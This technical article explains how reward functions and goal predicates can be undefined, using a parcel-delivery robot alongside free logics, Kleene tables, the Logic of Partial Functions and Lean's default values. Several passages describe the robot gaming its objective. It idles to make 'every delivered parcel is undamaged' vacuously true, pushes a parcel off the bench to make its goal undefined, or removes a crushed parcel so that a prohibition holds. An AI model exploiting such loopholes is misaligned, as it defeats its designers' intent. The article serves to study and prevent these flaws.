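# Specifying reward functions and goal predicates that are undefined on some inputs

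## What it means for an objective to be undefined

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule for judging how well a system has done. Engineers write the rule or train a model to supply it, then use it to select what the system does. An objective is undefined on an input when the rule gives no result for that input, for example because the formula divides by zero or refers to an object that does not exist. Many everyday rules have gaps like this, which do little harm while people apply the rules. Harrison (1996) observed in *Partial functions and undefined terms* that in informal mathematics our minds filter out the troublesome degenerate cases, perhaps subconsciously. Software filters them out only if someone programs it to, and the gaps matter most in software that searches for whatever scores highest.

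### Objectives as functions

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in a general form. The agent alternates between observing and acting, and the record of its observations and actions is called a history. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action the agent could take next, based on the history so far and the newest observation. A reward function assigns a number to a single step of the agent's behaviour or to a single episode, such as a day's work, while a utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome or history.

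A goal predicate is cruder. It is a condition on situations that should be true exactly when the agent has reached its goal. Predicates often feed rewards. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, trained a model to write C++ programs, and for one exercise, a phone-number cleaner, they ran twelve yes-or-no checks on each program. With b_k equal to 1 if check k passes and 0 if it fails, the reward was

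R = (1/12) · Σ (2b_k − 1),

so a program that passes all twelve checks earns 1, one that passes ten earns 2/3, and one that passes none earns −1.

A depot might score a delivery robot at the end of each day by dividing u, the number of parcels that arrived undamaged, by d, the number delivered. A day with 18 undamaged parcels out of 20 scores 0.9, and a day on which every parcel arrives damaged scores 0. On a day with no deliveries, the score would be 0/0, which is not a number.

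The ratio u/d is undefined when d is 0 because u/d means the one number x that satisfies d·x = u. When d is 20 and u is 18, that number is 0.9. On the idle day, d is 0 and u has to be 0 as well. Every number satisfies 0·x = 0, so the equation doesn't determine a score for that day.

The parcel score is therefore a partial function, meaning that it has a value for only some inputs of its type. Those inputs, here the days with d ≥ 1, are its domain of definition. A total function has a value for every input of its type. The parcel score would be total if its input type were declared as "days with at least one delivery" rather than "days".

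Declaring the narrower type can solve this when the agent can never reach the excluded inputs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that unreachable states may be deleted from a model. But the robot can reach an idle day by staying in the depot, so its own behavior determines whether the objective is defined for that day.

The standard formalism also gives a designer no way to record the gap. The same paper defines a reward function by the type R : S × A × S → ℝ, which requires a real number for every combination of a state, an action and a next state. Avigad (2020), in *Foundations*, a survey of the logical systems behind computer proof checkers, describes the same convention in first-order logic (the basic logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some"), where every function returns a value by assumption. A designer who starts from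 u/d in either setting has to fill the gap first, because otherwise the formula does not have its declared type.

### Where the gaps come from

At least five kinds of trouble can leave an objective without a value. They overlap, and one case may belong under two headings.

1. **An operation outside its domain.** The parcel score divides by zero on an idle day.
2. **A description that fails to single out one thing.** "The parcel on the bench" describes nothing when the bench is empty, and nothing in particular when two parcels lie on it. Logicians introduce a function for "the y such that…", as Avigad explains, only after proving that exactly one such y exists for every input. "The spouse of" fails that test for single people, an example from *Predicate Logic as a Modelling Language* (2014). A name or description that picks out nothing is a non-referring term, and some logics give sentences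 that contain one a third truth value beside true and false.
3. **An evaluation that crashes or never halts.** If a grader reports the share of tests that a program passes, and the program will not run, there is no share to report. *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training set-up with a separate penalty for exactly this case. The testing machinery can also break down, in which case the submitted program may be perfectly good.
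4. **A limit or expectation that does not exist.** One might score an agent by its average reward over the first m days, as m grows without bound. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gave a sequence with one good day, two bad, four good, eight bad, and so on. The average drops to 1/3 at the end of every bad run and climbs back to about 2/3 by the end of every good one, so it never settles. Each day's reward is well defined, and only the total verdict is missing.
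5. **A situation the specification has no vocabulary for.** The rule sorts parcels into delivered and undelivered, and then a customer keeps the contents and hands back the box.

The mismatch between an objective's vocabulary and a model's can extend to basic concepts. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend's suggestion that rival scientific theories may share too few concepts for either to be evaluated in terms of the other. Aristotle's physics explains why a rock rolls downhill by the purpose of its matter, while Newton's explains it by gravity. An instruction to respect the purpose of a rock's matter would therefore be undefined in Newton's physics. An agent that revises its own model of the world could similarly end up with an instruction that refers to concepts its new model lacks.

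Some of these sources are much easier to detect than others. A program can test whether a divisor is zero, count the parcels on the bench, or trap a crash. It cannot in general distinguish a computation that will never halt from one that is slow, which is why graders impose time limits. It also cannot determine from any finite number of days whether an average will converge. Missing vocabulary may leave no sign, because code with two bins will put the returned box in one of them and keep running.

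### Unknown, indifferent and incomparable

A score can be defined but unknown. Suppose the robot delivered 20 parcels and its damage sensor failed. The day still has a score, and the customers could determine it by counting the broken parcels. Until they do, the robot can work out only that the score is between 0 and 1. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study a formal version of this problem in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. The environment generates a reward at every step, and a second process, the monitor, either passes the reward on to the agent or hides it. In one of their examples, a human supervisor leaves, but the task stays the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

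Because the hidden reward exists, the agent has a principled way to act without seeing it. In one illustration, the agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it can never observe, either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. After enough attempts, it assumes the worst about going left and takes the gold. Kazemipour and colleagues consider every reward function that fits what the agent can observe, set each unobservable reward to the minimum of its permitted range, and look for the best policy in that worst case. The idle day has no true score, so there are no candidate values to be pessimistic about. A designer can still assign it a low number, but that is a decision about what the robot should do, and no later evidence could show the number to be mistaken.

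An undefined reward is easy to confuse with an unobserved one because papers use the same symbol for both. Kazemipour and colleagues write ⊥ for a reward that the agent did not see, while Avigad uses it for a special value meaning "undefined". The SQL standard likewise has a single null for data that is missing but applicable and data that is missing because the column does not apply, like the miles per gallon of an electric car. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind most databases, wanted a separate marker for each.

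An objective is **indifferent** between two outcomes when both have values and those values are equal. A day with 18 intact parcels out of 20 and a day with 9 out of 10 both score 0.9, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, which they call "distinct from having no preference at all". The two days that score 0.9 both rank above a day that scores 0.8. An idle day has no score, so it can't be ranked above, below or equal to any of them. Treating it as tied with another day would assign it a score.

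**Incomparable.** Sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equal. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call such options "incommensurable" and reserve "incomparable" for the stricter case in which no positive relation of value holds between them. In their main example, taken from Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. The conclusion that they are not equal either is known as the small improvement argument. Some critics think that one option is better or the two are equal, but that we don't know which. Others think it is indeterminate which of these relations holds, much as it can be indeterminate whether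 a man is bald. Chang allows for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called parity, under which the options are comparable.

The idle day poses a different problem from the two careers. Both careers are good to some degree by the standard in question but are hard to rank, whereas the idle day has no share of undamaged parcels to rank. It is closer to what Chang calls noncomparability. The number four and dreams cannot be compared for tastiness because neither has a taste, so the comparison can neither succeed nor fail. The match is imperfect, since Chang requires the standard to apply to at least one of the items for a comparison to succeed or fail, and a robot that weighs an idle day against a working day meets that condition. But the idle day is still like Chang's example in that the standard does not apply to it.

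Andersson and Hsieh add that philosophers generally consider noncomparability to be of no interest for practical reasoning. That seems fair for people, who don't need to decide whether the number four is tastier than a dream. The view fits programs poorly, because a program applies its one standard to every option the surrounding code passes to it.

### Why an optimiser makes the gap matter

A depot manager who fills in the robot's score sheet by hand can put a dash in the row for the idle day. An optimiser, meaning a procedure that picks the highest-scoring option available, can't work with a dash because it has to compare the options with one another. Decision theory states this requirement as the axiom of completeness: for any two options A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. Completeness is one of four axioms in a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar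 Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues use as their starting point. Preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks the gambles in the same order by its expected value. The parcel rule, as written, doesn't rank any pair that contains an idle day, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions. Some versions of the theory drop completeness, but an agent built on one of them still has to choose an action when its preferences don't rank the options.

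Suppose the robot has three plans for tomorrow: a careful route that would score 0.95, a fast route that would score 0.90, and staying in the depot, for which the score is undefined. If the designer gives an idle day a value v, the robot stays in whenever v is above 0.95. If the designer instead excludes plans that lead to an idle day, the robot goes out whatever the weather. But if there are no orders tomorrow, every plan leads to an idle day, and excluding them leaves the robot with no plan to choose.

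If the designer hasn't considered how to handle undefined values, the software's default behavior determines what happens. Floating-point arithmetic represents undefined results as NaN, short for "not a number". The documentation of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, gives an example of finding the largest of four entries: NaN, 4, 2 and 3. The ordinary function returns the position of the NaN. A variant ignores undefined entries and returns the position of the 4, and it raises an error if every entry is undefined. A robot that used the ordinary function to choose plans would choose a plan with an undefined score over any plan with a defined one.

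If one possible outcome of a plan has an undefined score, the plan's expected score is undefined too, even if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose a mountain route has a 95% chance of a normal day that scores 0.9 and a 5% chance that snow closes the road before the first delivery. Its expected score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (0/0), which is undefined because the second term is. Few real plans rule out a day with no deliveries, so few have an expected score until someone decides how to score such days.

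The alternative is a valley route that is certain to score 0.88. With the same roads, parcels and odds of snow, the robot's choice depends on how the designer treats snowed-in days. If the designer rules out every plan that might lead to an undefined day, the robot takes the valley route. If the designer discards only the snowed-in days and averages over the rest, the mountain route scores 0.9 and the robot takes it. If the designer gives a snowed-in day the value v, the mountain route scores 0.855 + 0.05v, which is more than 0.88 exactly when v is more than 0.5.

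## How logic evaluates a goal that mentions something nonexistent

A reward function that divides by zero has no value, and a goal predicate has a similar gap when it describes something that doesn't exist. Suppose the depot robot has the goal "the parcel on the bench is sealed" and the constraint "the parcel on the bench is not damaged", but the bench is empty. It isn't obvious whether the robot has met the goal or respected the constraint.

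Philosophers and logicians have worked out several answers. A designer needs one because code that checks either sentence has to handle an empty bench.

### Russell's analysis

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, argued that a phrase like "the present King of France" has no meaning by itself, although every sentence that contains it has one. On his view the goal does not pick out a parcel and then describe it. It makes a claim about what the world contains, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) splits into three parts. For the goal, they are:

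- there is a parcel on the bench;
- there is at most one parcel on the bench;
- every parcel on the bench is sealed.

With P for "is a parcel on the bench" and S for "is sealed", the whole claim is

∃x (Px ∧ ∀y (Py → y = x) ∧ Sx),

which reads "there is an x that is P, anything that is P is that same x, and x is S". Nothing on the empty bench is P, so the goal is false. It would also be false if two sealed parcels lay there.

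The constraint contains a "not", and there are two places to put it. With D for "is damaged", they give:

- wide scope: ¬∃x (Px ∧ ∀y (Py → y = x) ∧ Dx);
- narrow scope: ∃x (Px ∧ ∀y (Py → y = x) ∧ ¬Dx).

The sentence "The parcel on the bench is not damaged" can be read in two ways. On the wide-scope reading, it is true unless there is exactly one parcel on the bench and that parcel is damaged, so an empty bench makes it true. On the narrow-scope reading, it is true only if there is exactly one parcel on the bench and that parcel is undamaged, so an empty bench makes it false. Two damaged parcels also satisfy the wide-scope reading, because there isn't exactly one. A robot that had damaged a parcel could therefore comply by putting another one next to it.

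Russell thought "the King of France is bald" was plainly false, not nonsense. He also noticed that a sentence can be true even when a description in it refers to nothing. For example, the King in *The Tempest* might say, "If Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is my ..." This would remain true if Ferdinand had drowned and the King had no son.

Russell's analysis also preserves the law of excluded middle, the principle that for any statement A, either A or not-A is true. The King of France would not appear on a list of all bald things or on a list of all things that aren't bald. But "the King of France is not bald" is still true if the "not" has wide scope, because there is no such king.

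### Frege and Strawson: no truth value

The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised the main objection in 1950, arguing that people would not judge such a sentence false. A supervisor who hears "the parcel on the bench is sealed" while looking at a bare bench is more likely to ask "what parcel?" than to reply "no, it's open". For Strawson, the speaker presupposes that there is a parcel rather than asserting it, and when the presupposition fails, the sentence is neither true nor false. On this view, the constraint has no truth value either, because it presupposes the same parcel.

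Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, had anticipated part of this view. He treated a predicate as a function that takes an object and returns true or false. If there is no parcel to supply as the input, neither "is sealed" nor "is damaged" returns a value. Frege did not want such gaps in a formal language, so he gave empty descriptions a conventional object to refer to, an early case of a default value. "The King of France", for example, would refer to the empty class. Russell conceded that this might cause no logical error but called it "plainly artificial".

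Strawson's view fits some sentences better than others. *Presuppositional account of descriptions*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, notes that many people accept the view for "The King of France is bald" but that it is much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair". Someone who can see that the chair is empty can reject the second sentence without knowing anything about France. Similarly, "the parcel on the bench is in van 3" seems false to someone looking into an empty van. If judgements depend this heavily on context, they don't give a programmer a rule to apply to every sentence of the same form.

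### Free logics

Russell and Strawson were both trying to explain English. A designer can instead choose a formal language and decide how it handles terms that refer to nothing. In standard first-order logic, every name must refer to exactly one existing thing, and a proof may go from "everything is F" to "b is F" for any name b. Free logics drop that requirement, so they allow this step only with the extra premise that b exists, written E!b (Greg Frost-Arnold, *Free Logic*, 2024).

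Let b stand for "the parcel on the bench". When the bench is empty, E!b ("b exists") is false. Free logics differ in how they evaluate other atomic statements about b, which are those that apply a single predicate without "not", "and", "or" or "every".

**Negative free logic** makes every simple statement about a nonexistent thing false. If b doesn't exist, "b is sealed" is false, so the robot has not met its goal. "b is damaged" is also false, so "b is not damaged" is true and the robot has respected the constraint. Aristotle likewise held that if Socrates doesn't exist, "Socrates is well" and "Socrates is sick" are both false. An advantage is that every statement is still either true or false, and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" need no changes. One drawback is that "b = b" is false when b doesn't exist, which many people find hard to accept.

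The verdicts also depend on which predicates the language treats as basic, which is a more serious objection for a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) gives the example of a language that takes "adult" as basic and defines "minor" as "not an adult". A nonexistent person is then a minor, but would be an adult if "minor" were basic and "adult" were defined as "not a minor".

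The same thing can happen in the depot's database. Suppose it stores whether each parcel is open, and the code defines "sealed" as "not open". When the bench is empty, "b is open" is false, so "b is sealed" is true and the robot meets its goal without a parcel. Suppose the database also stores whether each parcel is intact, and the code defines "damaged" as "not intact". Then "b is not damaged" means "b is intact", which is false, so the robot violates its constraint. Both verdicts have reversed, although the sentences and the bench are unchanged.

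**Positive free logic** allows some atomic statements about b to be true, at least "b = b". In its most common form, the designer adds an outer domain of nonexistent objects and lets b refer to one of them, but still applies "every" and "some" only to things that exist. The goal and the constraint are then true or false depending on how the designer describes the nonexistent parcel.

People do seem to reason this way about familiar fictions. Frost-Arnold reports a 2010 survey by Piccinini and Scott in which about 82% of participants called "Santa Claus is fat" true, 7% called it false and 4% said it had no truth value. But no stories describe the seal on a missing parcel the way they describe Santa Claus's figure. The Stanford article makes this objection with 1/0. A positive logic makes 1/0 = 1/0 true, but nothing determines whether 1/0 > 1/0 or 1/0 ≤ 1/0 should be true. Any consistent convention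 would work, so someone has to pick one. A variant called supervaluation avoids this choice by calling a statement true only if it is true under every way of filling in the missing facts.

**Neutral free logic** gives atomic statements about b no truth value, apart from E!b. The logician Scott Lehmann's motto for it is "No input, no output", which applies Frege's idea about functions consistently. A calculator likewise displays an error for 1/x at x = 0. On this view the goal has no truth value. Whether the constraint has one depends on how "not" is read. With internal negation, the denial of a statement without a truth value also lacks one, so the constraint has none. With external negation the denial is true, so the constraint is true, as in negative free logic.

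The main objection to neutral logic is that it loses many logical truths. With internal negation, "b is sealed or b is not sealed" isn't true when the bench is empty, and neither is "if b is sealed, then b is sealed". Frost-Arnold doubts that any of the free logics is clearly better than the rest, and advises readers to decide which drawbacks they can accept.

### Kleene's tables and the Logic of Partial Functions

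A real objective usually combines several conditions, so a designer who allows statements without truth values has to decide how they affect the whole. Suppose the goal is "the parcel on the bench is sealed and the depot lights are off", and the lights are on. One policy, called weak Kleene after the mathematician Stephen Kleene, makes any compound with a valueless part valueless. The **strong Kleene** policy makes this goal false, because the lights alone are enough to defeat it. Here are the strong tables in full, with N for "neither true nor false":

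| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | F | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | T | F |
| T | N | F | N | T | N |
| F | T | T | F | T | T |
| F | F | T | F | F | T |
| F | N | T | F | N | T |
| N | T | N | N | T | T |
| N | F | N | F | N | N |
| N | N | N | N | N | N |

An "and" is false if one part is false, even if the other is N, and an "or" is true if one part is true, even if the other is N. "Every x is A" is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one is false, and N otherwise. Filling in a missing truth value can make an N result true or false, but it never changes a result that is already true or false.

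Engineers use these tables in the Logic of Partial Functions (LPF), which Lovert (2013), in *On the Mechanisation of the Logic of Partial Functions*, describes as the logic underlying the Vienna Development Method, an approach to specifying software and proving it correct. LPF treats undefinedness as a gap, that is, as the absence of a value and not as a special value. Suppose the depot accepts a day when

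d = 0 or u/d ≥ 0.9,

where u/d is again the share of delivered parcels that arrived undamaged. On an idle day the left side is true and the right side is N, so the condition is true. Reversing the two sides makes no difference in LPF. In most programming languages it would, because the computer evaluates the left side first and would attempt the division.

LPF also has a definedness operator, Δ. In *LPF and MPLω*, Middelburg and Renardel de Lavalette define ΔA as true when A is either true or false, and as false otherwise. A specification can therefore use Δ to state where a predicate is undefined. For example, Δ(u/d ≥ 0.9) is false on exactly the idle days. But no program can compute Δ in every case, because A may depend on a computation that never halts.

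Excluded middle does not hold in LPF. "u/d ≥ 0.9 or not u/d ≥ 0.9" is N on an idle day, so a proof can't treat every day as either good or bad without first showing that the ratio has a value. Proof by contradiction also needs more care, because if assuming not-A leads to a contradiction, A cannot be false but could still be N. LPF is inconvenient in practice because most automated provers rely on two-valued logic. Lovert found that their methods could not be carried over directly, and wrote that there was no consensus on the best way to handle undefined terms.

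Equality needs its own rule. Suppose the depot's rule is "today's score equals yesterday's score". If both days had deliveries, the rule is true or false in the usual way. Middelburg and Renardel de Lavalette distinguish three ways to treat the remaining cases:

| | One score undefined | Both scores undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Weak equality | N | N |
| Existential equality | F | F |
| Strong equality | F | T |

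If the robot is idle two days in a row, the two missing scores are equal under strong equality but not under existential equality. Strong equality suits a tester checking whether a new version of the scoring code behaves like the old one, since both versions should fail on the same days. Existential equality suits a manager who wants the robot to match a target score, because a missing score shouldn't count as matching a missing target.

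Weak equality is the basic kind in LPF, and Δ is enough to define the other two. If s = t is weak equality, then existential equality is

(s = t) ∧ Δ(s = t),

because the second part is false whenever either term is undefined. Strong equality adds an alternative for the case where both are undefined:

[(s = t) ∧ Δ(s = t)] ∨ [¬Δ(s = s) ∧ ¬Δ(t = t)].

MPLω, the other logic that Middelburg and Renardel de Lavalette compare, has only two truth values. Like negative free logic, it treats any atomic formula containing an undefined term as false. Its basic equality is existential, so t = t is true exactly when t has a value and can be used to test whether t is defined.

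### Every delivered parcel is undamaged

A goal can also be about nothing without containing an empty name or description. On an idle day, "every delivered parcel is undamaged" is true. Russell gives the standard reading of such sentences: "all men are mortal" means that if anything is a man, it is mortal. The goal therefore means

∀x (x is a delivered parcel → x is undamaged).

On a day with no deliveries, the "if" part is false for every x. Each conditional is therefore true, and so is the whole statement. Logicians call this **vacuous truth**. "Every delivered parcel is damaged" is true on the same day for the same reason. Adding a third truth value doesn't help, because every part of the sentence is already true or false.

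As Frost-Arnold notes, "all Fs are G" implies "some Fs are G" in Aristotle's logic, though modern logic dropped this inference. In Aristotle's logic, the goal would therefore imply that the robot had delivered something.

On any day with deliveries, every delivered parcel is undamaged exactly when the parcel score u/d is 1, so a designer could easily treat this goal as equivalent to a perfect score. On an idle day, however, the score is undefined but the "every" version is true, so a robot given only this goal can satisfy it by staying in the depot. Adding "and the robot delivered at least one parcel" rules this out and restores Aristotle's reading.

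Russell's analysis of "the parcel on the bench is sealed" already includes a clause requiring that there be a parcel on the bench. When the bench is empty, the goal is false only because of this clause, since the analysis's third part, "every parcel on the bench is sealed", is vacuously true. A programmer who checks the goal by looping over the parcels on the bench and reporting failure if one is open has left out the existence clause. On an empty bench, the loop finds no open parcels and reports success.

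### Goals and prohibitions

For the empty bench, the theories give these verdicts:

| Theory | Goal: "the parcel on the bench is sealed" | Constraint: "the parcel on the bench is not damaged" |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, wide-scope "not" | false | true |
| Russell, narrow-scope "not" | false | false |
| Frege and Strawson | no truth value | no truth value |
| Negative free logic, with "sealed" and "damaged" basic | false | true |
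| Positive free logic | depends on the convention | depends on the convention |
| Neutral free logic, internal "not" | no truth value | no truth value |
| Neutral free logic, external "not" | no truth value | true |

If every atomic statement about a nonexistent object counts as false, a robot can't achieve a goal such as "the parcel on the bench is sealed" by clearing the bench. But the same rule makes prohibitions easy to satisfy, because a prohibition negates an atomic statement, and the negation of a false statement is true. A robot that has just crushed the parcel can satisfy "the parcel on the bench is not damaged" by dropping it on the floor.

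Conditional instructions are lax in the same way. "If the parcel on the bench is heavy, the robot uses the trolley" is true whenever its "if" part is false. That part is false when there is nothing on the bench, so the robot has complied whether or not it uses the trolley. More generally, the rule makes a condition harder to meet when the empty term is in a plain assertion, and easier to meet when it is under a "not" or in an "if" clause.

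This asymmetry is often convenient. Before the first parcel of the day arrives, the robot has neither achieved nor damaged anything. Under the narrow-scope reading of the constraint, it would be violating the constraint all night. But this result depends on wording. As the database example showed, a prohibition becomes strict and a goal becomes lax if the programmer stores "intact" and "open" instead of "damaged" and "sealed".

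With a third truth value, N, for statements that are neither true nor false, the result no longer depends on whether the database stores "b is open" or "b is sealed". This requires an internal "not", which maps N to N, so that if one statement is N, the other is too. But the robot still has to choose between actions, so someone has to rank N against true and false. An empty bench fails both the goal and the constraint if only "true" counts as success, and satisfies both if N also counts.

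Scoring a goal without a truth value between a true goal and a false one can give a robot a reason to make its goal undefined. Suppose the goal is that the parcel on the bench is sealed, and it scores 1 if true, 0 if false, and r if it has no truth value. The parcel is open, and the sealing machine works 40% of the time, leaving the parcel open when it fails. Using the machine has an expected score of 0.4, while pushing the parcel off the bench scores r because the goal then refers to a parcel that isn't there. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave the value 1/2 to statements about a future that is not yet settled. If a designer used that value for r, a robot that maximizes its expected score would push the parcel off the bench instead of trying to seal it.

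With Δ, the designer can make the choice separately for each condition. "A and ΔA" is false when A is N, which suits goals. "A or not ΔA" is true when A is N, which suits prohibitions that should permit an empty bench. But the robot that crushed the parcel can still satisfy such a prohibition by clearing the bench, because the constraint applies only to whatever is on the bench when it is checked. A better constraint would be "no parcel that has been on the bench today is damaged". It is vacuously true until the first parcel arrives, and once the robot has crushed one, clearing the bench no longer makes it true.

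## Total extensions and default values

A designer who doesn't want a third truth value can instead make the function total. A **total extension** of a partial function agrees with it wherever it has a value, and has some value everywhere else. A total extension of the parcel score u/d keeps the scores of working days and gives an idle day some number. Ordinary two-valued logic then works for every sentence about scores, so "u/d ≥ 0.9 or not u/d ≥ 0.9" is true even on idle days.

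The designer can choose the extra value or leave it unspecified. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, uses chosen values. In Mathlib, its main mathematics library, 1/0 = 0 and the real square root of −1 is 0. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), 2 − 3 = 0. Lean's users call these **junk values**.

The alternative is **underspecification**. The function still has a value for every input, but the axioms don't determine that value outside the domain of definition. Gries and Schneider (1995), in *Avoiding the undefined by underspecification*, preferred this method because it is simple.

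Müller and Slind, in *Treating Partiality in a Logic of Total Functions*, compare such methods to shoe shops. In an underspecified shop, every customer leaves with a pair of shoes, but the shoes may not fit. In a shop with default values, the customer brings a pair and gets it back if the right size is out of stock. Lean's practice differs slightly because the person who defines a function picks its default once for everybody, whereas the shop's customer picks one on each visit.

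A default can be a meaningful value. One of Müller and Slind's programs replaces the variables in a formula with other expressions. If a variable has no replacement, the lookup returns the variable itself by default, which leaves that part of the formula unchanged, as the programmer wants. There is no equally obvious default for the score of an idle day.

### What each kind of default lets one prove

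In *Partial Functions in a Total Setting*, Finn, Fourman and Longley (1996) worked out underspecification in detail for a theorem prover. One of their examples is the function hd, which returns the first item of a list. The empty list, written [], has no first item, but hd [] still has some value. One can therefore prove "hd [] = 5 or hd [] ≠ 5", but neither half by itself.

Division by zero shows how the two methods differ. "Undecided" means that the axioms allow neither a proof nor a disproof:

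| Statement | 1/0 = 0 by choice | 1/0 unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0 = 1/0 | provable | provable |
| 1/0 = 5 or 1/0 ≠ 5 | provable | provable |
| (1/0) · 0 = 0 | provable | provable |
| 1/0 = 0 | provable | undecided |
| 1/0 = 2/0 | provable | undecided |
| 1/0 = 5 | disprovable | undecided |

An unspecified value is fixed, even though it is unknown. The expression 1/0 has the same value each time it occurs, so 1/0 = 1/0 is provable. Two idle days both score 0/0, so their scores are equal under either method, as they are under strong equality in the Logic of Partial Functions. But 1/0 and 2/0 have different inputs, so their values may differ unless a value is chosen.

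The statement (1/0) · 0 = 0 is provable under both methods because any number times 0 is 0. Finn and colleagues warn that this can mislead people who reason about programs. They define f by f(x) = f(x), which as a program calls itself forever, and g by g(x) = x · f(x). In their logic one can prove g(0) = 0, although a computer running g on 0 would never finish. The logic does not distinguish a program that never halts from one that returns an unknown number, so a designer who used it to prove that a grader's score is 0 would not have shown that the grader ever returns a score.

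Underspecification suits a designer who wants conclusions that don't depend on the missing value. Finn and colleagues give the example of a hardware component whose specification covers only some inputs. On other inputs, the component does something definite that the specification leaves open. Anything an engineer proves from the specification is true of every component that meets it. Likewise, if the designer leaves the parcel robot's idle-day score unspecified, anything proved about the robot holds whatever the score is. But the designer can't prove whether the robot goes out on a stormy morning, because that depends on the score.

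### Why the logic stays consistent

Lean defines division as a function that returns the usual quotient if the divisor isn't 0, and 0 if it is. Such a function exists, so true statements about it can't contradict each other. Schoolbook "proofs" that 1 = 2 by dividing by zero don't work in Lean. They start from 1 · 0 = 2 · 0 and cancel the zeros, which relies on the law (x · y)/y = x. This law fails in Lean when x is 1 and y is 0, since the left side is then 0/0 = 0, so Lean's library includes it only for y ≠ 0.

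In Lean, the conditions that mathematicians usually attach to division appear as hypotheses of the theorems about it. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*, give the example of the theorem that n/n = 1 for natural numbers, which has the hypothesis n > 0. Anyone can write n/n without proving anything, but replacing it with 1 requires a proof that n is positive.

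Finn and colleagues prove that underspecification is consistent by describing a model, a set of mathematical objects that satisfies all the axioms at once. They pair each function with a predicate, DOM, which roughly means that the definition determines a value for a given input. The axioms require the function to follow its definition where DOM holds and do not constrain its value elsewhere.

One of their examples is a function that finds the difference between two natural numbers by counting up:

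diff(x, y) = 0 if x = y, and 1 + diff(x + 1, y) otherwise.

diff(2, 5) = 1 + diff(3, 5) = 2 + diff(4, 5) = 3 + diff(5, 5) = 3. But diff(3, 2) counts up from 3 and never reaches 2. DOM holds exactly when x ≤ y, and for those inputs one can prove that x + diff(x, y) = y. We build the model by taking the values that the definition determines and filling in the others arbitrarily. Every axiom is true in this model because none of them restricts these arbitrary values. No function could satisfy contradictory axioms, so the axioms are consistent.

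This works even for a definition that no number could satisfy, such as g(x) = g(x) + 1. The equation applies only where DOM holds. If DOM held for some x, then g(x) would equal g(x) + 1, which is impossible, so one can prove that DOM never holds for g. Each g(x) is then a number that the axioms don't specify.

### The default as a threshold

Consistency guarantees only that a default won't produce a contradiction, not that it is a sensible objective. If an idle day scores c and the robot expects a fraction p of its parcels to arrive undamaged, it delivers only when p is greater than c. The score assigned to a day with no deliveries is therefore also the success rate that the robot must expect to exceed before it delivers anything.

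The same threshold applies when the robot isn't sure of reaching a customer. If a plan has a probability q of delivering at least one parcel, its expected score is

q · p + (1 − q) · c = c + q · (p − c).

The score rises with q when p is above c and falls with q when p is below c, so in the second case the robot prefers plans that are likely to fail. Suppose c is 0.9 and p is 0.7. A reliable van that gets through half the time scores 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, and a broken-down van that gets through one time in ten scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88, so a robot that had to take one of them would take the broken-down van.

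Lean's convention sets c to 0, so the robot goes out whenever it expects at least one parcel to survive, even if it expects to break nine out of ten. If c is 1, the robot has no reason to leave the depot, since no working day can score more than 1.

A better value has to come from outside the formula. Suppose the depot earns $10 for each undamaged parcel and loses $40 for each damaged one. The expected profit per parcel is

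10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40,

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.8. Setting c to 0.8 therefore sends the robot out when deliveries would make money and keeps it in when they would lose money. If the cost of a damaged parcel changes, c should change too. Reinforcement-learning designers face a similar choice when they decide what an episode should earn if it ends early or crashes.

A junk value also depends on how someone happens to write the formula. The share of undamaged parcels is 1 minus the share of damaged ones, so on any working day

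u/d = 1 − (d − u)/d.

In Lean, the left side is 0/0 = 0 on an idle day, and the right side is 1 − 0/0 = 1. A programmer who replaced the left formula with the right one would move the threshold from 0 to 1, and a robot that used to go out in all weather would stop going out. Tests on past working days wouldn't reveal the change, because both formulas give the same score on those days. The verdicts of negative free logic depended on wording in the same way.

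Truncated subtraction can also distort an objective on working days. Suppose the score is the number of undamaged parcels minus the number of damaged ones, and the programmer declares it to be a natural number, so that negative results become 0. A safe plan delivers 5 parcels intact and breaks 4, for a score of 1. A risky plan has an even chance of delivering 10 intact or breaking all 10. Without truncation, the risky plan's expected score is (10 − 10)/2 = 0, which is lower than the safe plan's. Truncation raises the score for breaking all 10 from −10 to 0, so the expected score becomes (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and the robot chooses the risky plan.

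Another problem is that a default may equal a legitimate score. If an idle day scores 0, a manager reading the log can't distinguish it from a day when every parcel arrived broken. Müller and Slind describe a method called lifting, which tags every result to show whether the input was in the function's domain. With the tag, the manager can tell the two days apart, but the robot still needs a rule for comparing a result tagged as outside the domain with a number.

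### Theorem provers as a test case

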